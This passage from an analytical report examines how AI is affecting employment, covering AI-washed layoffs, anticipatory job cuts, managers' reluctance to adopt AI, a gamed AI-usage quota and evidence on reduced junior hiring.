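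Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that counts the layoffs, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI for job cuts too, and that they connect it to long-term plans. Firms copying one another could explain this spread, but so could AI becoming useful to more kinds of firms.

The numbers are small in either case. In 2026 employers attributed about 13,000 announced cuts a month to AI, less than 1% of the 1.5 million to 1.8 million job losses in a typical month in the United States. New claims for unemployment benefits stood at 181,000 in early December, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with a wave of hasty AI dismissals across the economy, though firms could still be hiring less.

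### AI washing

AI washing here means attributing job cuts to AI when they have other causes. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman 2026) explains that the research firm Forrester also uses the term for cuts that firms make too early because they expect AI to take over the work. The difference helps predict whether firms will rehire. A firm that blamed AI for cuts caused by falling sales may hire again when sales recover, whereas one that cut jobs in expectation of AI will wait for AI that can do the work.

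The best evidence of AI washing comes from firms that give different reasons to different audiences. Since March 2025, New York State has let employers tick a box for "technological innovation or automation" on the notices they must file before large layoffs. None of 160 companies ticked it, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had cited AI efficiencies elsewhere (Rumage, 2026, *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*). Either the companies exaggerated AI's role to investors or they played it down to the state. A lawyer might well advise playing it down, so the share of companies that could truthfully have ticked the box is probably above zero.

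Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. After Amazon announced 14,000 cuts in October, he said they were not really AI-driven, at least for now, and blamed layers of staff built up during years of fast growth.

Rumage describes a poll by the careers site Resume.org in which nearly 60% of American hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining cuts or reduced hiring because it sounds better than financial trouble. Only 9% said that AI had fully replaced any roles. Such polls are partly publicity for the companies that run them, but respondents have little reason to invent an unflattering answer.

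The consultancy Oxford Economics made a broader case in a briefing on January 7, 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. It suspected that some firms were presenting routine cuts as good news for investors instead of admitting that demand was weak or that they had hired too many people. Employers had attributed only 4.5% of the cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI, it noted. It also argued that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were replacing workers at scale, and that it wasn't.

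The first figure is out of date, since the share has risen to 21%. The productivity test could not detect small-scale replacement. Even if AI had taken over all 142,393 jobs in Challenger's 2026 count with no loss of output, American output per worker would have risen by only about 0.1%, far too little to notice. The test shows that AI had not replaced millions of workers by the end of 2025, but it can't show whether any particular company was telling the truth.

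Investors don't seem to reward these announcements much. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced AI-related layoffs, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Executives may still remember exceptions such as Block, whose shares jumped, and the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI.

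Even if a firm's share price doesn't react when it mentions AI in announcing job cuts, the firm could still benefit, because the mention may prevent a fall. The older job cuts that Caves and Krepps studied lowered share prices by 1.65% on average. The two studies cover different periods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Some companies that cite AI when they cut jobs are already using it to replace workers. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* is generally skeptical of AI as an excuse for layoffs, but it accepts that AI agents were already displacing workers in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance department. The company was cutting 2,500 jobs, or 5% of its staff, and only some of those jobs can have been in finance.

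In other cases, AI leads to layoffs even though it hasn't replaced the workers. Ma and his colleagues found companies that laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it. Amazon, for instance, was cutting staff while planning to spend more than $200 billion in a year, much of it on data centers.

### Cutting jobs in anticipation

An anticipatory layoff is a cut that a firm makes because it expects AI to do the work later. The most quoted evidence is a survey of 1,006 executives around the world by Tom Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, published in the Harvard Business Review in January 2026. Work Forward gives the breakdown:

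| Response to AI | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate cuts in anticipation | 39% |
| Large cuts in anticipation | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation | 29% |
| Large cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

Large cuts based on expectations of AI were about ten times as common as large cuts based on results (21% compared with the 2% in the last row). News reports often compare the 2% with the 60% who made anticipatory cuts of any size, which overstates the gap because the 2% covers only large cuts. The survey also relies on executives' own accounts of their motives. An executive who cut jobs for financial reasons might prefer to call it preparation for AI, so some of these anticipatory layoffs could be AI washing.

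The 60% also sounds larger than it is because it is a share of executives, not jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that 44% of firms in a survey of American finance chiefs by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks planned some AI-related cuts during the year. The economists who ran the survey calculated that these plans amounted to 0.4% of jobs, or about 502,000, about half of them white-collar.

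Firms also cut less than they expect to. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey thought that AI would reduce their organization's staff within a year. When McKinsey repeated the survey in 2026, 14% reported a reduction, and 39% expected one in the coming year (*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 2026). The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with Davenport and Srinivasan's 60% unless many of the cuts they recorded were small, or other departments in the same organization were hiring.

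McKinsey's result is evidence against the view that firms copy one another's cuts before AI can do the work. If imitation were that strong, more of the firms that expected to make cuts should have made them. Talk about AI cuts appears to spread much faster than the cuts themselves, which is closer to what Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

Firms that do cut staff have so far gained little financially from it. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports on a survey of 350 executives by the research firm Gartner. About 80% of their companies had reduced staff, but the reductions had no correlation with financial returns. Zepeda (2026), in *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say*, adds that these were billion-dollar companies already using AI agents or other automation, so the 80% doesn't apply to firms in general.

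If AI had successfully replaced the staff who were cut, the companies that cut deepest should have saved the most on salaries without losing output. Their returns were no higher, which suggests that losing the staff also hurt them, or that struggling companies cut more and would have done worse without the cuts. The savings may also not have arrived yet.

### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that went too far in replacing workers with AI. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Kenneth Corrêa, an author interviewed by People Managing People, said the company had discovered that AI couldn't handle everything.

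But Klarna did not restore its former size. Rumage reported in March 2026 that the company had shed 40% of its workforce through a hiring freeze motivated by AI and expected to lose another 33% by 2030, which would leave about 40 employees for every 100 it started with. Klarna reversed its policy on who should answer certain customers but kept nearly all of the reduction in staff, so a headline about the rehiring would be misleading.

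There is no reliable count of how often firms reverse AI cuts. Firms may bring employees back as contractors or hire in another country, and neither would appear as a reversal in their staffing plans. The nearest precedent is the earlier removal of management layers. Littler and colleagues found that about 10% of firms had restored some of those layers. If AI cuts follow the same pattern, most of the posts will not be restored, including some that a more patient firm would have kept.

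### Whether a cut made for show removes the job

Some announced job cuts don't remove any employees. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to please investors and never carried out. Share prices stopped rising on such news a few decades ago, once investors noticed. A company can also announce that it is cutting vacancies it was never going to fill.

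Employees who are dismissed lose their jobs whether or not the firm's stated reason is true, but what happens to their posts depends on whether the work still needs doing. In the earlier example, AI saved the accounts team the equivalent of three jobs, leaving 680 hours of work a week. If the finance director cuts five jobs to impress the board, the remaining 15 people can cover only 600 of those hours. Each would have to work more than five extra hours a week, even if reassigning the tasks took no time.

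The director could hire two people back, which would bring the team to 17, the size it would have been if she had cut only three. She could let the month-end close take longer, or drop some reports. If nobody misses the reports, the team was overstaffed before it had any AI, and the owners would have wanted the cut anyway, even though she made it for a bad reason. Or she could wait. If, a year later, a better model saves another 80 hours, AI will have replaced the people she cut too early. With AI improving as fast as it did in 2026, a director who cuts a year too early may never have to admit the mistake.

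The wait could be longer than she expects, because early cuts make people less willing to help with the next step. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after companies announced AI-related layoffs. Firms whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive, although the low productivity may have come first, since working for a failing company might sour people on its AI projects. But the 15 people left on the accounts team have an obvious reason to resist, having just watched five colleagues lose their jobs to software that couldn't yet do the work. They can withhold what they know about which suppliers have special terms and which of the AI's reconciliations are wrong.

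## Whether managers hold AI back in practice

The finance director needs the accounts manager to choose tasks for the AI, check its work and report honestly on how well it does. If managers hold AI back to protect their teams, news that AI threatens jobs should make them less willing to use it, and compensation should make them more willing. An experiment with office managers shows how such news affects them, but the closest test of compensation comes from factories.

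### An experiment with 2,000 managers

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run over two days in November 2025 with about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Each had at least one direct report, and the average was about eight. After answering some questions about their work, each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, assigned at random. One summarized research on how AI could displace workers, another summarized research on how it raises productivity, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

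The managers then answered questions about their plans. The table compares those who saw each of the first two videos with those who saw the control video.

| Managers' answers about | Displacement video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Using more AI in their own team | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Arguing for more AI in the organization | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| Staff numbers in their team over the next year | −0.21 | −0.08 |
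| Arguing for hiring rather than layoffs | 0.00 | −0.07 |

The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied among managers who saw the control video. About half of that group scored below its average for planned AI use, compared with about two in three managers who saw the displacement video. If one manager were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the displacement video would plan to use AI less about 62% of the time.

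The effect on staffing was about half as large. After the displacement video, 58% of managers scored below the control group's average for staff numbers, compared with 50% of the control group. The fall was 0.33 among American managers and 0.08 among British ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. However, the gap between the countries was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for other differences between the managers.

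The productivity video slightly increased managers' willingness to argue for AI on average, but Merritt and colleagues don't consider this effect meaningful. Most managers needed no persuading. Before the videos, about 70% expected their team to use more AI over the next year, and fewer than 3% expected it to use less. The productivity video had a clearer effect, of about 0.2 standard deviations, on managers whose teams seldom used AI.

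Because managers started out so positive, the displacement video probably left most of them less enthusiastic about AI but still planning to use more of it.

### Less AI and fewer staff

The displacement video led managers in the experiment to plan, on average, for less AI and fewer staff. A manager who only wanted to protect the team would have planned for less AI and at least as many staff, while one who saw AI as a cheaper substitute for employees would have planned for more AI and fewer staff.

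Merritt and colleagues interpret this as a general retreat, perhaps because the video made the future seem more uncertain. Managers who had expected to hire reduced their AI plans the most, which fits this explanation, since expansion is risky when the future is unclear. This pattern would also fit managers protecting their growing teams.

Another explanation is that the staffing questions were about what managers expected to happen to staff numbers. The accounts manager could expect to lose five people without wanting to. When the researchers asked what managers would argue for, the displacement video had no effect on their support for hiring. So managers may have concluded that their superiors would cut staff and become less willing to support AI adoption, without changing their own views on staffing. That would be a mild form of headcount protection, though the experiment can't confirm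 it.

The study also cannot show whether managers were worried about their own position, felt sorry for their employees or thought less of the technology. Lower expectations of AI's benefits statistically account for nearly 40% of the fall in planned AI use, and greater concern about its risks for another 30%. But the researchers measured these beliefs after the video, and a manager who had turned against AI for another reason might also rate its benefits lower.

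The managers came from Prolific, an online panel whose members tend to be more comfortable with digital tools than the general population. They stated their intentions minutes after watching one short video, with no consequences for themselves, and nobody checked what they did at work the next week. On the job, an accounts manager has heard the same warnings many times and also has a director asking for results.

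Even so, the experiment suggests that executives can create some of the resistance they complain about. A director who introduces AI as a way to shrink the department may get less help with it than one who promises faster month-end closes. But if the second director then cuts staff anyway, managers elsewhere in the company will be less likely to believe the next such promise.

### How workers kept a better tool out of soccer-ball factories

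The best evidence that employees can stop a useful technology comes from Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a metal die they invented for cutting pentagonal panels out of artificial leather. It cuts about 272 pentagons from a sheet that used to yield about 250. This lowers the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

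In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms for free and expected them to adopt it quickly. After 15 months, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked the other owners why, the most common answer was that their employees resisted. More than 90% of firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. The owner would save leather but the cutter would earn less, so some cutters misled owners about the die's value. By contrast, one large firm paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus. It had bought 40 of the dies, though it was not in the group that got one for free.

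In September 2013 the researchers offered a bonus to one cutter and one printer at each of 15 firms, chosen at random from the 31 that were still in business. The cutter would get $150 and the printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die competently. The other 16 firms got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those in the bonus group had adopted it, and none of those in the other group had. If the bonus had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2% chance that all five adopters were in the bonus group.

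The two bonuses together cost less than the median firm could save in a month with the die. Owners could also have raised the cutters' piece rate. Even if the die had doubled the time it took to cut pentagons, fully paying the cutters for the extra time would have added only about 0.15% to costs, compared with savings of about 1% on materials.

This weakens the argument that owners would find a way to buy managers' consent for a few percent of the savings. Most owners in Sialkot had a similar opportunity for 15 months and didn't take it. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the owners either never thought of changing how they paid people or thought the change was more trouble than it was worth. But the median saving was only about $413 a month. A finance director who could save $460,000 a year has far more reason to find out what is preventing it.

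The analogy with office work has other weaknesses. The die replaced no one and, if anything, required slightly more cutting labor, so a month's pay could more than cover a cutter's loss. A clerk who expects AI to take over their job would want much more. The resisters in Sialkot were also workers, whose real authority came from knowing the tool better than the owner did, whereas the accounts manager would be deciding about other people's jobs. Eight of the 13 firms in the bonus group hadn't adopted the die after six months, so pay was probably not the only obstacle.

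Money may also be the wrong compensation for a manager. Narayandas and Zhang, whose framework the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes, recommend giving managers the right to overrule the AI, a new role that relies more on judgment, and a credible promise of another position if theirs is eliminated. They expect these measures to work only in combination. For example, a manager who can overrule an AI that does all the interesting work keeps some authority but may still feel useless. This is plausible, but it is only a proposal, unlike the bonus in Sialkot.

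### Managers who exaggerate what AI can do

Middle managers are more skeptical about AI than their superiors. Wharton Executive Education's *Your AI Investment Isn't Paying Off Yet. Here's Why* (2026) describes a survey of leaders at American companies with revenues above $50 million. In the survey, 45% of executives and 27% of middle managers reported significant returns from their first AI investments, while 56% of executives and 28% of middle managers thought their company was adopting AI faster than its competitors.

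Managers who want to protect their teams have a reason to report poor returns from AI, but they also see its mistakes, which executives may never hear about. *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It's Costing Companies* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in the two groups' roles, time horizons and experience with AI. Executives are too optimistic about their employees' enthusiasm for AI, which leaders overestimate by a factor of more than two, according to Lovich, Meier and Taylor's *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*.

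Some middle managers may be encouraging this optimism. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) draws on interviews with 50 of them. When an AI tool failed to produce a usable draft, managers wrote it themselves and pretended the AI had done it. They did this because they were afraid of losing their jobs and their superiors expected them to be optimistic about AI. Enriquez doesn't say how she chose the 50 or how many pretended, so her essay is evidence that this happens but not that it is common.

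Aghion and Tirole's model implies that the accounts manager has a reason to play down the AI's successes, but these managers did the opposite. The difference may depend on what a manager fears most. A manager whose own job is safe can protect the team, but one who might be cut next may prefer to look like someone who gets results from AI, even if this puts the team at risk. Office politics could then cause a hasty cut that nobody in the department wanted. Suppose the accounts manager reports that the AI now does the bank reconciliations, when two clerks are redoing them by hand. The director may cut the two clerks, and the reconciliations will then go wrong.

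Other employees hide their use of AI. *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers*, a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports on 18 interviews with partners, managers and junior consultants at two major consulting firms. The juniors said desk research that once took days now took 30 minutes. But some employees avoided acknowledging that they used AI, because the firms still rewarded billable hours and individual effort.

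The managers in these firms had to check the AI's output for errors, teach juniors to use it and answer clients' questions about it, on top of their other work. Many teams immediately spent the time AI saved on client work. Conversion can therefore be close to zero even if no manager opposes AI, and directors may find it hard to tell an overworked manager from an obstructive one. Teams did better when the firm temporarily lowered its targets for billable work and set aside time for learning. But consulting firms sell their employees' time, so they have an unusual reason to fill any hours that AI frees.

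### What a quota for AI use produced

A company can try to overcome reluctance by making AI compulsory. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, 28% of American managers and 22% of British ones said their firm required employees to use it.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales employees an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents and customer records, but only 14.8% of the employees tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month and threatened to fine employees who repeatedly fell short 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% had tried the assistant.

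The quota brought in many new users, but about two fifths of employees had still never sent a query. Those who used the assistant often did so only to reach the target. Among active users, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% sent no more than 220. Nearly a third of all queries were unrelated to work or repeated one the employee had already sent that month.

In July the head office lowered the target to 100. Branches adopted the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target reduced the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or irrelevant queries made up about 90% of the drop. Managers reduced both their total and low-quality queries by more than other employees did, so they had apparently been padding their numbers too. Sales employees sold 7% more under the lower target, perhaps because they wasted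 less time on the quota, although this result comes from only eight branches.

As with Amazon's gamed leaderboard, the number of queries was a poor measure of how much work AI was doing. A quota can get people to try a tool without making them tell the finance director which tasks they no longer need to do.

The company's change of target is also a rare measurement of delay inside a firm. Of 42 branches, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year. The delay seems unlikely to have benefited anyone, since employees had complained about the old target and the new one cost nothing to introduce. The head office had announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for written confirmation. If more than a third of branches can take over five months to make a change like this, a slow AI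 rollout isn't good evidence that managers are resisting it.

### Differences between firms with the same AI

If some managers hold AI back and others don't, firms that buy the same product should use it to very different extents. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organizations for their employees. The firms adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026, so some had it more than two years before others. Of 417 listed American companies with an account, seven sent no messages in the financial years the study covers, though some of them may have only just bought it.

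Larger companies were more likely to buy the product but used it less per employee. After adjusting for industry and finances, the study's estimates imply that a company with ten times as many employees as another generated about a fifth as much AI output per employee. This could be because larger companies have more layers of management, have a larger share of employees who don't work at a computer, or bought the product for only a few departments.

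The timing of growth in ChatGPT Enterprise use suggests that AI's capability was holding back at least some use, whatever managers thought. The product's total output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. In early 2026, use accelerated at about the same time in firms that had adopted it in different quarters. If the main obstacle had been managers who gradually came to accept AI, use should have accelerated earlier in firms that had started earlier. A better product explains the common timing more easily.

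Managers also use ChatGPT themselves. Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users at the average firm, more than any other identifiable level of seniority. They sent fewer messages than the average user in their firm, while the youngest employees sent eight or nine more a week. But the records don't show how many managers each firm employs, so we can't tell whether managers are more or less likely than other employees to use AI. A manager who uses ChatGPT to write emails might also still oppose giving clerks' work to an AI agent.

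None of these data show why one firm uses AI more than another. They also don't show who decided, what that person stood to lose or whether the firm employed fewer people afterward. The date of adoption may depend only on when a budget came up for renewal. A firm that hardly uses ChatGPT may use another company's AI. Chatterji and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors, don't claim to have identified causes.

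### From reluctance to delay

Estimating how many months of delay reluctance would cause requires an assumption about managers' behavior. Suppose that managers who score below the control group's average in Merritt and colleagues' experiment delay AI by a year, and that all others start at once. The displacement video raises the share who delay from about 50% to 67%, so it lengthens the average delay by two months. If reluctant managers delayed AI by three years, the video would add six months. The one-year and three-year delays are invented, and the video's effect may not have lasted a week. But the calculation shows that even a large change in attitudes adds only a moderate delay unless reluctant managers can hold AI back for years.

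How long managers can hold out depends on their superiors, whom the experiment leaves out. The owners in Sialkot let their cutters keep out a better tool for 15 months, and most might have done so for longer if the researchers hadn't intervened. But those owners had little money at stake and no rival that was visibly pulling ahead. No comparable experiment shows managers delaying a technology that would shrink their own teams. The first item on Merritt and colleagues' list for future research is whether managers' intentions turn into real decisions about AI and staff.

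There is therefore good evidence that the prospect of job losses makes managers less willing to promote AI, but only weak evidence on how long this delays a firm's adoption of it. There is also little reason to think that most managers are trying to keep AI out. They already use it, and many are under pressure to use it more.

However, managers can accept AI and still want to keep their staff. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, managers who expected their teams to use more AI also tended to plan for more employees. An accounts manager like this would welcome the software, report honestly that it saves 120 hours a week, and then ask to keep all 20 people because they have so much other work to do. If such managers are common, office politics will lower conversion more than it delays adoption, and a firm could use plenty of AI daily for years before its staff numbers fell.

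## How firms shrink roles: fewer hires or more dismissals

An accounts manager who welcomes AI but asks to keep all 20 people may still end up with a smaller team. If two clerks resign and the finance director leaves their posts empty, the team shrinks to 18 without anyone having to decide who is redundant. The director could instead dismiss two people. Either way the firm loses two roles, but labor statistics record the first case as fewer hires and the second as more separations (dismissals, resignations and retirements). So far, most studies of AI have found fewer hires and no rise in separations.

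### Programmers at firms that bought GitHub Copilot

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from programming. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the spread of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. The 5,414 multinational firms they studied employed 45 million people, including 38% of American programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

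Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would not isolate its effect, because the buyers had been growing faster before the product existed and technical hiring was falling almost everywhere from March 2022, ten months before its launch. After the release of ChatGPT, the eventual buyers hired 10.1% fewer technical staff relative to other firms than before, yet their technical workforce was 6.7% larger. Given the earlier trends, neither figure is good evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs.

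To estimate Copilot's effect on hiring, Raymond and Dillon needed a reason for firms to buy it that was unrelated to how many programmers they wanted. They used the dates of firms' regular reviews with GitHub's sales staff. All the firms already stored and managed their code on GitHub, and their contracts had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their first review since the launch with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower.

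The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so if it affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been much larger than 7.6%. The logarithm of hiring fell by 0.079, and the probability that a firm had Copilot rose by 19.3 percentage points. Dividing 0.079 by 0.193 gives a fall of 0.41 in the logarithm, or 34% in monthly hiring. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29%, the study's main figure. That figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% estimate is statistically firmer, but it measures the effect of a review rather than the effect of Copilot itself.

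The decline was concentrated in junior jobs in the four most code-heavy technical roles, which include software engineering. Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, but their hiring of experienced ones did not detectably change. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption lowers this share to 52%. Beginners gain the most from AI in experiments, but a junior's coding tasks are also easy to hand over separately, whereas an experienced engineer's coding is tied to designing systems and being responsible for them. Firms also became choosier about experienced recruits, who had on average 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a graduate degree.

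A general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants, whom nearly all the firms employed.

Separations did not detectably change, though the data rule out only increases of more than about 12%. Technical headcount didn't detectably change within a year either, but that is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because lower hiring shrinks a workforce slowly. The average firm had 823 technical employees and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% reduction in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. The estimated fall in headcount was 1.6%, which is close to that but too small to distinguish from zero. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap would become detectable only after about two years, at roughly 3.5%. If the 29% figure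 is right, a firm that adopted Copilot would make about 16 fewer hires a quarter, and after a year at that rate it would have nearly 8% fewer technical staff than otherwise.

Copilot explains only part of the slump in technical hiring. Hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for 10% of that decline counting only the average effect of a review, 19% counting the firms that a review led to adopt it, and 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as those firms did. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of the rest.

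### Why the purchase waited for a meeting

The study works only because large firms buy software slowly. Before a programmer there can use Copilot, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to vet the supplier, make sure the company's code stays private, and negotiate a price. A manager who wants the tool outside the usual cycle must write a business case, wait for each of these departments, find money in the budget and get everyone into a meeting, whereas a contract review brings the same people together anyway.

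Even for ordinary GitHub licenses, the share of firms buying more rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms that didn't yet have Copilot bought it each month. At that rate, half of them would still not have it after 17 months. By mid-2025, two and a half years after the launch, 62% of the firms had Copilot.

Purchase approvals can delay AI even when nobody opposes it. The programmers may want Copilot and the finance director may be happy to pay for it, but they still have to wait. This delay comes from procedure rather than politics, although the procedure also gives each department a chance to block the purchase. A security officer who would be blamed for a leak, and gets no credit for faster programming, has a reason to do so. The wait can recur with every new product, but once a firm has a product, the supplier can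 put a better model inside it without another round of approvals, as GitHub did with Copilot.

The study's data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Two rivals that can do more of a programmer's work on their own, Claude Code and Cursor, launched their enterprise versions that August and October. Agents now finish many programming tasks by themselves, so the study may understate what firms do today, and the effect may since have reached experienced engineers. The study could also overstate the long-run effect if firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected more from Copilot than it delivered. The companies studied are also old and large, with an average age of 47 years and more than 8,000 employees. A start-up might respond to cheaper software by writing more of it and hiring more programmers.

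### What executives report and expect

Programming is an extreme case. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not changed their firm's headcount over the previous three years.

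Executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expected a cut of 1.4% and American ones 1.2%. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labor laws may explain the smaller effects expected in Germany and Australia. That can't be the whole explanation, because British executives expected larger cuts than American ones even though British law protects employees better. The researchers also asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them. These executives expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures.

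The average may not reflect a few very deep cuts. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted any reduction above 5% as 7.5%, even if a company planned to shrink by two fifths, as Block did. About 8% of firms expected a reduction above 5%, and if their true average were 20%, the overall reduction would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which may hire people.

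Executives in the American and British panels have been good at forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Forecasting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder, and they used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. Their expectations are also changing. British firms expected a reduction of 0.8% in early 2025, and that figure nearly doubled within a year.

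Some of the same economists put new questions to American executives in March 2026. As Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, report, the executives expected AI to reduce hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. That is a forecast of hiring, not of total employment, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier one. In a separate survey of the central United States in May, nearly half of firms expected no noticeable effect on their staffing over the next year, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*

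One reason for such modest numbers is that most firms have not bought much AI. More than half of the American firms planned to spend no more than $200 per employee on it in 2026, although a few big spenders pulled the average up to $2,068. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found from annual reports that only 11% of these large American companies had built AI deeply into their operations in 2025. About two thirds of those were technology companies. Politics could be one reason why firms spend so little, but a firm that has hardly bought any AI provides little evidence of whether its managers would let AI shrink their teams.

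### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms shrink mainly by hiring less, people at the start of their careers should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in the records of ADP, a payroll company. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and followed them from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to June 2026.

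The number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. Young workers' separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the gap came from hiring.

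Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. Exposed jobs differ from others in many ways, above all in how many of them require a degree. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, it shrank from 19 points to 6 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. If young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gaps are better estimates of AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of that effect.

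Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and some economists think the increase explains the fall in junior hiring. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) responds that rates affect employment as a whole but do not explain well a decline concentrated among beginners. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may fit office work badly. Adjusting for remote work, another proposed explanation, reduces the gap only to 15 points.

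A return to normal after the pandemic boom in office hiring doesn't explain the gap either. Relative to other occupations, the exposed ones had already fallen back to about where they were in 2018 and 2019 by November 2022, and they kept falling after that.

The ADP payroll sample may exaggerate the problem nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in that sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ on education, health and government, where the survey found that exposed jobs for young people grew. Young bookkeepers who can't get jobs at insurance companies may be finding them at hospitals.

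Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more basic objection that the same thing happened in downturns long before generative AI. They used government data to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. By late 2025, young workers in exposed industries had lost about 16% relative to the other groups. The same calculation gives 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession.

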